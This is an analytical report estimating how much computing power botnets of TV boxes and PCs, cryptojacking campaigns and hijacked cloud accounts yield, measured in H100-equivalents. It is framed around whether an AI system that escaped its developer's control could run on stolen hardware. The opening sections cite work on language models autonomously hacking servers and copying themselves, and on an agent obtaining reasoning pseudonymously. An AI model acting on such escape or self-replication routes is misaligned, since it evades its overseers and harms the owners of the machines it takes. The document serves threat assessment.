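# Botnets, cryptojacking and hijacked cloud accounts as substitutes for purchased compute

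## What stolen computing is and how it is measured

Stolen computing is processing capacity that someone uses without the permission of whoever owns the machine or pays for it. Criminals have taken it for decades. They use infected home computers to flood websites with traffic, mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers, and, more recently, run queries on hosted language models with other people's credentials. People who study AI risk also want to know how much computing such theft yields, because an AI system that escaped its developer's control would need machines to run on and would start without a bank account to pay for them.

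One argument for optimism about a misaligned AI (a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended) rests on its lack of a bank account. Large models are expensive to run, and renting machines by the hour requires an identity, a means of payment and a willing provider. Police and banks have long practice in cutting off criminals' money, so even an AI that earned something by fraud might struggle to spend it on hardware. An escaped copy would also start far behind its developer. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) puts the developer's initial resources at 100 to 1,000,000 times those of the copy.

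A thief doesn't have to rent computing. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had language models break into deliberately vulnerable test servers and install working copies of a model there, without buying anything. They acknowledge, however, that few internet-facing servers have graphics processors suited to the job, and that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure. Whether theft can replace renting therefore depends on how much computing a thief can take, of what kind, and for how long before the owner notices. These quantities can be estimated from records of ordinary crime, provided the units are right.

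### What the thief holds

A botnet is a collection of many devices that an operator has infected and controls remotely. The operator can use each device's processor, memory, internet connection and network address, though the owner goes on using the device and may switch it off at any moment. The processor is often the least interesting of these resources. *Resource Hijacking* (2019), an entry in the public catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, lists both using a victim's processor to mine cryptocurrency and selling the victim's bandwidth to proxy networks, which route strangers' traffic through the victim's connection. A botnet's size is therefore weak evidence about the processing power its operator uses or wants.

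Cryptojacking is the mining of cryptocurrency on machines or cloud accounts without the permission of whoever pays for them. Mining converts computation directly into money and needs little else from a machine, so it is the closest thing to a direct measure of stolen processing. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), an entry on the theft of processing power, lists servers and cloud systems as common targets because of their available resources, and notes that personal devices are also targeted. It also records that some mining malware shuts down rival miners on the same machine, since they compete for processor time. An infected device can both belong to a botnet and mine, so adding a botnet estimate to a mining estimate may count it twice.

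A thief with the credentials to somebody's cloud account can buy computing at the owner's expense, up to the account's quota (the provider's limit on how much of a resource one account may use). The thief can rent servers, including servers with data-centre accelerators, and install any software on them. The thief can also buy answers from a model that the provider runs, a practice known as LLMjacking, but this doesn't give the thief control of a machine. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), the companion entry on cloud services, notes that an attacker may switch on a service the victim never used, and that the victim then bears the cost and loses quota.

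### Arithmetic, memory, bandwidth and link

Four properties determine what a machine is good for. The first is its arithmetic rate, the number of calculations it performs each second. AI work consists largely of multiplications that can be done in parallel, and accelerators are much faster at it than ordinary processors because they do enormous numbers of them at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about AI progress, counts a chip as relevant to AI only if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,000. That measure multiplies the peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, so the threshold is 250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which few machines outside data centres reach.

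Memory is a harder limit than processor speed. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers set during training, and a machine must hold them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. If they don't fit, the thief must choose a smaller model, compress the weights or split the model across machines.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to processor, gets less attention than arithmetic speed but often matters more. A conventional model reads all its weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). If the weights fill 60 gigabytes, a desktop computer whose main memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second needs 1.2 seconds per token, however fast its processor, while an accelerator with 3,000 gigabytes a second needs 0.02 seconds. Bandwidth is less limiting when a machine handles many requests together, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them,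 or when a model uses only part of its weights for each token. A single rate still cannot describe a machine, so *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed separately for each AI-assisted attack it models.

The network link matters most when the machines have to work together. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines distributed compute as many processors, servers or data centres working together on a divided workload. Machines inside a data centre do this over very fast connections, but infected home computers have domestic broadband. The largest model that Air and colleagues' agents copied was about 119 gigabytes, which would take about two hours and forty minutes to transfer over a steady connection of 100 megabits a second. Once a model is split across machines, data must cross the link again for every token, and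 each crossing adds delay.

How much these properties matter depends on whether the thief wants training or inference. Training produces the weights and usually requires a large group of processors to exchange corrections constantly for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model. Separate copies can work on separate tasks with little contact, so scattered machines suit inference far better than training, as long as each machine, or each small group of them, can hold a copy. An escaped AI that had taken its weights along would need only inference to keep operating, and it might manage even without the weights. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needs neither a copy of its weights nor computing for training, because it gets its reasoning from commercial providers that sell access pseudonymously. Such an agent would depend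 on those providers continuing to serve it.

### The H100-equivalent

Comparing home computers with a data centre requires a common unit. An H100-equivalent is about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the peak rate of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre accelerator. Fifty graphics cards that can each perform 20 trillion such operations a second make one H100-equivalent.

Measuring in 16-bit operations is a convention, and some sources use a different one. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates the size of AI data centres, divides a site's peak rate in 8-bit operations by the H100's 8-bit rate of 1,979 trillion per second. (Nvidia's data sheet gives double that rate, assuming the chip can skip many of the multiplications.) The two conventions agree for chips that run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. An older graphics card that runs no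 faster at 8 bits scores half as much under Epoch's convention, so an estimate of stolen computing could be half as large for the same machines. Epoch AI adds that its measure suits training, and that inference more likely uses 4-bit numbers.

A more serious problem is that H100-equivalents don't account for memory or network connections. Those fifty graphics cards match an H100 in arithmetic, but their memory is split among fifty houses, with perhaps 8 gigabytes in each, linked only by home internet connections. This hardly matters for guessing passwords, but it may make the cards useless for running one large model. A total in H100-equivalents is therefore best read as an upper limit.

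The amount of computing a criminal needs also varies. *Small models, big threats* found that ten V100s, accelerators Nvidia introduced in 2017, would provide more computing than its upper estimate for any attack it considered. That is a little over one H100-equivalent, and the paper prices such a system at only thousands of dollars second-hand. According to the paper, nobody has fully shown that models of the size it assumes are good enough for those attacks. If they are, a criminal hardly needs to steal computing, and the amount of computing starts to matter for frontier-scale models, which have a trillion or more parameters (individual weights).

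### The capacity formula

The usable computing in a collection of stolen machines is a product of five terms:

*usable computing = machines held at one time × share online × share with suitable hardware × rate per machine × share of that rate that can be used*

Each share applies to the machines left after the previous step. "Suitable" means suitable for a given task, so a botnet's capacity for mining differs from its capacity for running a language model. The final share accounts for the owner's use of the machine and the time the processor spends waiting on memory or the network.

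The operator of a hypothetical botnet of a million home computers wants to run a small language model that needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Term | Assumed value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Machines held at one time | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 machines |
| Share online | 40% | 400,000 machines |
| Share with suitable hardware | 2% | 8,000 machines |
| Rate per machine | 20 trillion operations a second | 160 H100-equivalents |
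| Share of that rate that can be used | 10% | 16 H100-equivalents |

Multiplying a million machines by 20 trillion operations per second gives 20,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1,250 times the 16 that the botnet delivers. A purchased H100 doesn't run at its peak either. If its owner gets 40% of peak performance from it, the botnet does as much work as 40 purchased chips.

The values are made up, and errors in them multiply. If each of the three percentages could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the answer lies anywhere between 2 and 128 H100-equivalents. The percentages also depend on one another, because machines with good graphics cards belong disproportionately to people who play games, who may switch them on only in the evening and then use the card themselves. Using the average share online across all infected machines would then overstate the result. The formula gives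 a rate, so the total work a thief gets also depends on how long the machines stay stolen. For example, 16 H100-equivalents for ten days come to 3,840 H100-hours.

### Why headline figures need conversion

Press reports and indictments often give the number of machines ever infected, and seldom the number held at one time. The cumulative number keeps growing even when the botnet stays the same size. If an operator infects 10,000 devices a day and keeps each for 20 days on average, the botnet settles at 200,000 devices, but the cumulative count reaches 3.65 million after a year. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked Hajime and Mozi, two botnets of small internet-connected devices, and found that both gained and lost devices steadily each day while their totals stayed fairly stable. The study attributes most of this movement to devices restarting, so many of the infections that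 appeared new each day were probably devices that had been infected before.

A count of network addresses can be lower or higher than the number of infected machines. A home router usually puts every machine in the house behind one address, which hides infections, while many internet providers periodically reassign addresses, which makes one infected machine look like several. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of a Dutch clearing house for reports of infected machines, used daily averages to limit the effect of reassignment, because earlier research had found that it distorts counts over periods longer than 24 hours. For Kimwolf, a botnet of Android television boxes, Security Affairs' *Massive Android botnet Kimwolf infects millions, strikes with DDoS* reported 3.66 million addresses in total but a one-day peak of about 1.83 million. Daily counts miss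 machines that are switched off that day, which XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* gives as one reason the security firm could not see the whole botnet. This omission does not distort an estimate of capacity, since a machine that is off computes nothing. But multiplying a count of devices seen online by the full share of devices online would exclude some offline machines twice.

Money is the hardest measure to convert into computing. Air and colleagues put the rent of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so a fraudulent bill of $10,000 might represent 2,500 to 4,000 H100-hours. That could be one chip for months or a thousand chips for an afternoon, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which. If the thief rented ordinary servers, the same $10,000 bought many more machine-hours but no accelerators. If the thief ran queries on a hosted model, it bought tokens at a price that includes the provider's margin,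 and the thief never controlled a machine. An analyst can use a dollar figure in the formula only after learning what the account rented, at what price and for how many hours.

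## Botnets of home devices and the processing power they hold

The largest botnets consist mostly of cheap devices in people's homes. The police and security firms that disrupt them announce sizes in the millions, but they are often vague about how many devices the operator could use at one time, and they rarely describe the hardware.

### How researchers count infected devices

The malware on an infected device regularly contacts one or more control addresses, usually domain names, for instructions. In sinkholing, researchers gain control of one of those names so that infected devices connect to the researchers' server, which logs where each connection comes from. XLab did this to the Kimwolf botnet at the start of December 2025 and counted only connections that followed the botnet's own protocol, to exclude unrelated traffic.

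The log records network addresses rather than devices, and home addresses change, so some boxes appear in it more than once. XLab saw about 1.36 million active addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December. These figures add up to 4.69 million, but many addresses appeared on more than one day, so only about 2.7 million were distinct.

Some of the extra addresses belonged to additional devices. On 4 December other control servers went down, and boxes that had lost contact with them tried XLab's address. XLab also held only some of the control addresses, and not every version of the malware used those. It therefore treats that day's peak as close to a lower limit, and estimates that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. The estimate is reasonable, but it is still based on one day's addresses.

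There is no standard way to convert a count of IP addresses into a count of devices. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies*, the security firm Synthient estimated that Kimwolf had over two million devices but saw about 12 million addresses a week, or roughly six per device. Another firm, TrendAI, found 3.8 million addresses between June and October for XCPE, a botnet of TV boxes that Google and its partners disrupted in autumn 2026. Playtech's *Peste 1,3 milioane de dispozitive Android, infectate printr-o portiță ascunsă în televizoare* compares this with an estimate of 1.3 million devices, which gives about three addresses per device over four months. The ratio depends on how internet providers in the affected countries assign addresses and on how much of the botnet researchers can see.

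The date of a count matters just as much. Sality is a botnet of infected computers that dates from 2003. Investigators have linked more than 11 million addresses to it, but its operator had access to at most a million machines at once, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). By the time the authorities disabled it in August 2026, little more than 15,000 machines remained, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*. An analyst could cite any of these numbers as Sality's size, and the largest is over 700 times the smallest.

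The count of active devices can fall sharply without the botnet shrinking. Within days of the December peak, XLab saw only about 200,000 active Kimwolf devices a day. The operators had replaced the control addresses in their malware, so many devices may have stopped contacting the server XLab was watching.

Researchers can also estimate a botnet's size without sinkholing. Mirai, the botnet that made insecure cameras and recorders notorious in 2016, spread by having each infected device search the internet for others to infect. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, monitored a large block of unused addresses and recorded which devices probed it. They found that infections peaked at about 600,000 and stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of the botnet's life.

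### The largest documented botnets

| Botnet | Date | Reported size | What the number counts | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | October 2009 | 7 million | Addresses | Windows PCs |
| Mirai | November 2016 | 600,000 | Addresses probing for new victims at about the same time | Cameras, recorders, routers |
| 911 S5 | 2014 to 2022 | 19 million | Addresses over the whole period | Windows PCs |
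| BadBox 2.0 | March 2025 | Over 1 million | Devices, estimated | TV boxes, tablets, projectors |
| Aisuru | Third quarter of 2025 | "Millions" | Devices, estimated | Routers, cameras and similar devices |
| Kimwolf | December 2025 | Over 1.8 million | Devices, estimated from addresses | Android TV boxes |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad together | March 2026 | Over 3 million | Devices, no method given | Recorders, cameras, routers, TV boxes |
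| Asocks | May 2026 | At least 17 million | Devices, no method given | Computers, phones, tablets, routers, cameras |
| NetNut, also called Popa | July 2026 | At least 2 million | Devices, estimated | Smart TVs and streaming boxes |
| XCPE | November 2026 | Over 1.3 million | Devices, estimated | Mostly TV boxes |

The old PC botnets look enormous partly because their totals count IP addresses rather than machines. Conficker's 7 million comes from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that logs connections from infected machines. The US Justice Department reported 19 million for 911 S5 when it announced the arrest of the alleged administrator in May 2024. Those addresses had accumulated over eight years, and the department said only that they belonged to "millions" of home Windows computers.

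Asocks had by far the largest reported size of the botnets disrupted since March 2026. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC (2026), reported at least 17 million infected devices and 200 control servers but did not explain how investigators had counted. NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026) identified the network as Asocks, a service that rented out home internet connections.

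The botnet's operators may never have had 17 million devices at once. Asocks advertised roughly 7 million addresses, according to Tech Times' *Botnet Takedown Dismantled 200 Servers* (2026), and a seller has no obvious motive to understate its stock. In 2024 the security firm HUMAN had traced about 190,000 infected devices that fed the service, according to BGR's *Huge Botnet Linked To Russia Infected Over 10 Million Devices*. HUMAN was following one infection route, so its count may have missed most of the network. The police may have counted every device that ever connected, which would explain why their figure is higher than the advertised one, but they have published nothing that confirms this or rules it out.

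Estimates of BadBox 2.0's size also grew with each announcement. HUMAN estimated over one million devices in more than 220 countries, as SecurityWeek reported, and Google put the number above 10 million when it sued the operators in July 2025. For XCPE, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) gives 1.3 million boxes, which Synthient calls conservative, according to Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices*. Google also expects its action to cut off at least 10 million further devices. Various criminal groups that had paid for access to XCPE control those devices and infected them by other means, so the two figures do not add up to a botnet of 11 million under one operator.

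Adding up the rows of the table would count many devices more than once. Aisuru and Kimwolf, which XLab attributes to the same group, ran on the same devices for part of autumn 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) found NetNut's software among the components of BadBox 2.0 and called measuring the size of such networks "extremely challenging". It also found that operators who lose devices buy capacity from their competitors, so several firms may count the same TV box as part of their networks.

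The combined figure of three million devices for March 2026 comes from the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, which describes most of the devices as things like video recorders, web cameras and routers. This seems to conflict with Kimwolf's reported two million TV boxes, which would make up most of the total. The announcement's list of examples is probably incomplete. The mix of devices affects estimates of computing power because routers and cameras usually have even less memory than a TV box.

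### What operators sell

Many infected TV boxes are unbranded or little-known models that connect an ordinary television to streaming services. Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes the BadBox 2.0 devices as low-cost products made in China and shipped worldwide, some with the malware already installed. Buyers of the XCPE boxes had less reason to be suspicious because Google had certified the manufacturer's products. The infected boxes stay plugged in for years and seldom get security updates, and their owners never check what software is running.

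Operators mainly want the home internet connection, which the device's owner pays for. They sell access to it through residential proxy services, whose customers want their traffic to look like an ordinary household's. KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) lists account takeovers, advertising fraud and the mass copying of websites for AI projects among the uses. Operators also use the devices to flood websites with traffic, for themselves or for paying customers. XLab estimates Kimwolf's capacity for such attacks at nearly 30 trillion bits a second. That is about 17 million bits a second for each of 1.8 million devices, which is a lot for such a cheap device.

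Of the commands that XLab tracked, 96.5% were for relaying traffic through Kimwolf's devices, and the rest were for attacks. This percentage doesn't measure time, traffic or income, and researchers count commands in very different ways. XLab recorded 1.7 billion attack commands in three days of November 2025, while the U.S. Justice Department cites court documents that allege a little over 25,000 for Kimwolf in total. The percentage is still good evidence of how the operators routinely used the devices, because the malware could also run programs of their choosing. They could have installed mining software on nearly two million boxes but instead installed software for selling bandwidth.

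The prices help explain why. One of the programs they installed came from ByteConnect, which offers app developers $490 a month for every 10,000 users if 70% agree to share their connection. XLab calculates that 1.8 million devices would earn $88,200 a month at that rate, or about 5 cents per device. Owners of infected boxes aren't asked for consent, so the calculation should arguably assume that every device shares its connection, which would raise the rate to 7 cents.

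Air and colleagues' rental price works out at $2.50 to $4 an hour for an H100, and about 21,000 TV boxes match one H100 in arithmetic, as the next calculation shows. At the same price per operation, each box's processor would bring in 9 to 14 cents a month. Nobody would pay that much for computing scattered across thousands of homes. Maskify, a service that sold Kimwolf's connections, charged 30 cents per gigabyte, according to TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics*. At that rate, half a gigabyte of traffic a month sold for more than renting out the processor could plausibly bring in. Relaying traffic also leaves the processor mostly idle, so the box's owner has less reason to notice.

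Operators of PC botnets have behaved differently. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* reports that Glupteba, a botnet of Windows computers, mined cryptocurrency on its victims' machines and stole their passwords. The preference for bandwidth is therefore strongest on devices with the weakest processors. But this preference is only evidence about market value, and someone who wanted to run their own software on the boxes would care about their processing capacity, whatever its price.

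### Two million TV boxes in H100-equivalents

A common design for a cheap TV box has four Arm Cortex-A53 processor cores running at about 1.5 billion cycles a second. Each core can perform at most eight 32-bit operations per cycle, which gives

*4 cores × 1.5 billion cycles × 8 operations = 48 billion operations a second.*

The A53 cannot do 16-bit arithmetic faster, so the same figure can be compared with the H100's 16-bit rate. Two million boxes could theoretically perform 96 quadrillion operations a second, equivalent to 96 H100s. Twelve standard AI servers with eight accelerators each have the same theoretical capacity.

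The rate per box could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Newer Arm cores handle 16-bit numbers at double speed, and most boxes have a small graphics processor that could contribute something, but many routers and cameras fall well short of 48 billion. These errors don't change the general size of the answer. Even 17 million boxes, the number the Dutch authorities reported for Asocks, would come to only about 800 H100-equivalents.

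An operator can't use all the infected devices at once. On 23 November 2025 a cloud provider recorded an attack from 450,000 addresses, and XLab confirmed that Kimwolf took part. The attack shows home devices working at the same time, although more may have been online and idle, and some of the addresses may have belonged to other botnets. At the rate above, 450,000 boxes come to 22 H100-equivalents. If video playback, memory delays and heat leave the operator a quarter of that, the usable total is between 5 and 6. The quarter is an assumption, since nobody seems to have tried this.

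Two million boxes with one or two gigabytes of memory each have 2 to 4 million gigabytes in total, several hundred times as much as 96 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. But each box can use only its own memory, and Android takes up a good part of that. The rest might hold a language model of one or two billion parameters with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. Memory in such boxes delivers roughly 5 gigabytes a second, so a model that fills half a gigabyte could produce at most ten tokens a second. A botnet of this kind could run a vast number of very weak models, but running a strong one would mean splitting it across thousands of homes, and the connections between them would add delays.

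### Personal computers

An ordinary four-core desktop processor from the past decade runs at 3 billion cycles a second and performs 32 operations per core per cycle. Its peak is therefore 384 billion operations a second, eight times that of a TV box. A million such PCs, the size of Sality at its height, come to 384 H100-equivalents, not counting any graphics cards. The 15,000 machines that Sality had left at the end come to fewer than six.

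Graphics cards can change the total greatly, because one good card outperforms dozens of ordinary processors. Nvidia's RTX 3060, for years among the most common cards in gaming PCs, peaks at about 25 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so forty of them make one H100-equivalent. The number of infected PCs with a card like that is the hardest figure in the calculation to estimate.

The best public data on home graphics hardware come from the Steam Hardware Survey, which Valve conducts among users of Steam, its online game store. In 2025, roughly two thirds of the surveyed machines had at least 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. But Steam users play PC games, and many of them bought their machines for that purpose. Office computers and cheap laptops usually have only a basic graphics unit, built into the processor, that uses the computer's main memory.

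Infected PCs aren't a random sample of either group. Old machines without security updates are easy to infect and rarely have good graphics cards. But some malware comes bundled with pirated software, as 911 S5's did, and that may well attract people who play games. The table below therefore uses two very different assumptions about graphics cards. One is the illustrative 2% share from the capacity formula, and the other applies the Steam survey to every infected PC.

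| Stolen hardware | Machines or cards that contribute | Peak operations a second, each | H100-equivalents on paper | Memory in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two million TV boxes | 2,000,000 | 48 billion | 96 | 1 to 2 gigabytes |
| A million PCs, processors only | 1,000,000 | 384 billion | 384 | Often 8 to 16 gigabytes |
| Graphics cards, if 2% of those PCs have a suitable one | 20,000 | 25 trillion | 500 | 8 gigabytes or more |
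| Graphics cards, if the owners resemble Steam users | 667,000 | 25 trillion | About 16,700 | 8 gigabytes or more |

A million PCs have a theoretical peak of about 900 to 17,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly all of the difference comes from a share that botnet researchers don't measure. If 40% of the machines are online and a quarter of their peak rate is usable, the range falls to about 90 to 1,700.

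### What volunteers delivered

Folding@home, a project in which volunteers let researchers use their computers to simulate how proteins move, offers a check on these numbers. It grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million when the COVID-19 pandemic began. *SARS-CoV-2 simulations go exascale* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) conservatively estimates its peak at 1.01 quintillion operations a second, from about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million processor cores. That equals roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents. The project claimed more than twice as much on its website in April 2020. The simulations mostly use 32-bit arithmetic, so the same cards might manage more operations a second at 16 bits, if they had the circuits for it.

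The method used here for PCs would have overestimated Folding@home's processing power. At the RTX 3060's 32-bit rate of about 13 trillion operations a second, 280,000 cards equal about 3,600 H100s, and 4.8 million cores add about 460. The total of roughly 4,000 is four times the published estimate. Part of the gap exists because many volunteers in 2020 had older, slower cards, but multiplying peak rates by the number of devices clearly tends to overestimate the processing power of home computers.

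Folding@home also had advantages that a botnet operator lacks. Its volunteers chose to take part, often with their best hardware, and were happy to leave it running at full load. The work also suited their computers, since each one received a separate piece of the simulation and could return the result days later without contacting another volunteer's machine.

The highest figure for PCs is the hardest to reconcile with this check. If a million infected machines resembled those of Steam users and 40% were online, the operator would have about 267,000 good graphics cards running at once. That is almost as many as Folding@home had at its peak, when volunteers worldwide were contributing theirs. An estimate closer to 100 H100-equivalents is more plausible for a botnet of a million PCs, though one that spread mainly among gamers could have several times that.

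## Cryptojacking as a measure of processing power taken

Income from cryptocurrency mining is better evidence of stolen processing than a count of infected devices. Double counting and exaggeration can inflate the count, but mining pays in proportion to the work the machines have done.

Computers mine cryptocurrency by guessing solutions to a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds a valid one receives newly created coins. Each guess is called a hash, and the number of guesses per second is the hash rate. An ordinary PC might take years to win a reward alone, so miners join pools, which divide each reward according to how many guesses each member contributed. Pools need an address to pay, so mining malware usually contains the address of the thief's wallet. Many pools publish how much they have paid to each address, so researchers who extract an address from the malware can look up those payments.

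### Why thieves mine Monero

A hijacked PC now earns practically nothing from mining Bitcoin, because dedicated chips took over that work years ago. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) traced less than $5,000 in mining-pool earnings to the Bitcoin addresses it found in malware. The thieves had mostly moved to Monero, which hides who pays whom and can still be mined on ordinary processors.

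Monero's developers deliberately keep mining practical on ordinary processors. Since late 2019 Monero has used an algorithm called RandomX, which generates and runs a small random program for every guess. A chip designer can't build the steps into hardware, because they change each time. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), a review that another cryptocurrency project commissioned, describes the algorithm as resistant to both dedicated chips and graphics cards. RandomX mainly needs memory. Its documentation gives 2,080 mebibytes, or about 2.2 gigabytes, for the fast mode, which most PCs and servers can spare.

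### From coins to processors

Monero creates 0.6 coins per block and adds a block every 120 seconds, according to MiningBoard's *Monero Hashrate*. That makes 720 blocks and 432 coins a day. Miners also collect transaction fees, which are small enough to ignore here. The number of processors behind a campaign is then

*processors = (coins per day ÷ 432) × hash rate of the network ÷ hash rate of one processor.*

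The network's hash rate varies a lot. CoinWarz, a site that tracks it, lists a record of 7.54 billion hashes a second on 16 January 2026, while Kryptex's *XMR mining pool* showed 4.91 billion on 25 July. Kryptex's *AMD Ryzen 9 9950X CPU* lists 27,000 hashes a second for that processor, a 16-core chip near the top of the desktop range. At the July rate, a thief would need about 182,000 of these processors to match the whole network, and each would earn less than one coin a year.

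The formula can be tested on a botnet that the security company Akamai shut down. Dahan (2025), in *Cryptominers' Anatomy*, describes how his team submitted bad results until the network banned the server the botnet used to connect. CFOtech UK reports that one botnet stopped this way had been running at 3.3 million hashes a second and earning an estimated $26,000 a year. The calculation below takes only the income from that report and combines it with the Monero price of $386 and the network rate of 5.78 billion hashes a second that MiningBoard's *Monero Difficulty* showed in May 2026.

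| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Income per day | $71 |
| Coins per day, at $386 each | 0.18 |
| Share of the 432 coins issued | 0.043% |
| Hash rate, at that share of the network | 2.5 million a second |
| Processors, at 27,000 hashes a second each | 91 |

The result is about a quarter below the reported 3.3 million hashes a second, which is close given that the price and the network rate come from a year later. The reported rate is equivalent to 122 of the AMD processors. The botnet probably consisted of many more machines, because old ones are far slower. When RandomX's developers tested a pre-release version, a four-core laptop processor from 2017 managed 1,200 hashes a second, and it would take 2,750 of those to match the reported rate.

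The same arithmetic helps explain why the operators of TV-box botnets sell bandwidth. Most of the boxes lack the memory for RandomX's fast mode, and the slow mode requires 16 times as many memory accesses. Arnold Nakamura, who writes anonymously about Monero, says the Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist computer with a better processor than the typical TV box, computes only about 50 hashes a second. Two million boxes at that speed would have earned about $87,000 a month in May 2026, or 4 cents each. That is slightly less than the 5 cents that XLab calculated for Kimwolf's bandwidth.

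### The whole network as a ceiling

Nobody knows how much Monero mining is illicit, but it can't exceed the network's total hash rate. Expressing that limit as processing power requires converting hashes into arithmetic operations, and the conversion depends on the processor. For three quite different processor models, the table shows how many units would produce the 4.91 billion hashes a second of July 2026, and their combined peak arithmetic rate. The peak rates are calculated as for TV boxes, at base clock speed, with 64 operations per core per cycle for the newest chip and 32 for the other two. The server's hash rate comes from Nakamura.

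| Processor | Hashes a second | Processors needed | Peak operations a second, each | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X, 16-core desktop | 27,000 | 182,000 | 4.4 trillion | 800 |
| AMD EPYC 7763, 64-core server | 50,000 | 98,000 | 5.0 trillion | 490 |
| Intel Core i7-8550U, 4-core laptop | 1,200 | 4.1 million | 0.23 trillion | 940 |

Depending on which processors the miners own, the number of machines varies by a factor of 40, but the total arithmetic varies by only a factor of two. The newest chips can handle some 16-bit formats faster, which might double the figure in the first row. At the record rate of January 2026, the range would have been about 760 to 1,450 H100-equivalents. All the world's Monero miners, including honest ones, together have roughly the capacity that Folding@home's volunteers supplied in 2020.

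A second estimate, based on the operations needed per hash, is much smaller. SChernykh, in *RandomX v2 testing*, counts about 4.46 million operations per hash for the original version of the algorithm. Multiplied by the July hash rate, that is 22 quadrillion operations a second, or 22 H100-equivalents. The comparison is loose because these are mostly general-purpose instructions rather than the multiplications that AI needs. A plausible explanation for the gap between 22 and 800 is that mining leaves most of a processor's parallel arithmetic circuits idle. The table assumes that somebody could use those circuits, so it is the better guide to what the same machines could do with other software.

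The true ceiling was lower for at least part of 2025. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) attributes an average of 23.38% of blocks in its measurement period to Qubic, a pool that mined openly and once claimed to control a majority of the network. If all of Qubic's miners were willing participants, thieves had at most about three quarters of the network in those months.

### What researchers have traced to malware

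Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil made the most thorough attempt to add up what thieves earned. They collected about 4.5 million malware samples dating from 2007 to 2019. A file normally counted as malware only if at least ten antivirus products flagged it, and as a miner only if it showed signs of mining, such as connecting to a known pool. That left about a million miners and 200,000 helper programs. They inspected the files and ran them in isolated systems to extract wallet addresses. They then grouped samples that shared a wallet or infrastructure into campaigns, and queried the pools for payments to those wallets.

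The researchers found 2,235 Monero campaigns that earned a total of about 741,000 coins, or 4.37% of all Monero in circulation. The coins were worth about $58 million at the exchange rates on the payment dates, although nobody knows when the criminals sold them. Ten campaigns earned 60% of the total. The largest, which the researchers named Freebuf, earned 22%, while 2,013 campaigns earned fewer than 100 coins each. For two of Freebuf's seven wallets, a mining pool also disclosed the number of network addresses that had connected, which was only 5,352 for one and 8,099 for the other.

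The 4.37% is a minimum in several respects. The researchers could not value 4,980 accounts they found at MinerGate, a pool popular with malware operators, because it published no earnings. They also missed malware that few antivirus products recognised, files that resisted analysis, and earnings from private pools. The figure could be too high if criminals also used their own computers to mine into the same wallets, but the researchers consider this unlikely.

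The figure is also a share of coins rather than of computing. Monero issued coins much faster in its early years, when the network was small and a few machines could mine many coins. One campaign that began in 2014 mined 32,886 coins, worth $53,000 when the pools paid them out. Another, from 2016, mined only 23,300 but made about $2 million. The average therefore gives heavy weight to years when mining a coin took little processing power.

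If thieves still held 4.37% of the network in July 2026, they would have had about 215 million hashes a second, equivalent to 8,000 of the AMD desktop processors or 35 H100s. This assumption is weak, because the 4.37% estimate is seven years old and the algorithm has since changed. But even if the real share were five times as high, the total would be about 175 H100-equivalents, divided among hundreds of competing criminals.

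Smominru was one of the largest mining botnets researchers have measured. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* describes a sinkholing operation in early 2018 that found more than 526,000 infected Windows machines, most of them probably servers. The botnet's operators had mined about 8,900 Monero and were adding 24 a day, worth $8,500, or about 50 cents per machine per month. After Proofpoint had the main wallet banned, the operators switched to a new one and recovered two thirds of their hash rate.

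In early 2018 a Monero block paid roughly 5 coins, or 3,600 a day, so Smominru's 24 coins a day gave it about 0.7% of the network. Dividing by 432 coins a day instead would give 5.6%, which is far too high, because the fixed reward of 0.6 coins a block began only in 2022, according to Arnold Nakamura's *Monero Roadmap 2026*. The network then ran at about 900 million hashes a second in early 2018, under an older algorithm, so Smominru contributed about 6 million, or 11 per infected machine. A desktop processor of the time could manage a couple of hundred. The half a million infected machines therefore did the work of perhaps 25,000 to 30,000 processors at full speed, or around ten H100-equivalents.

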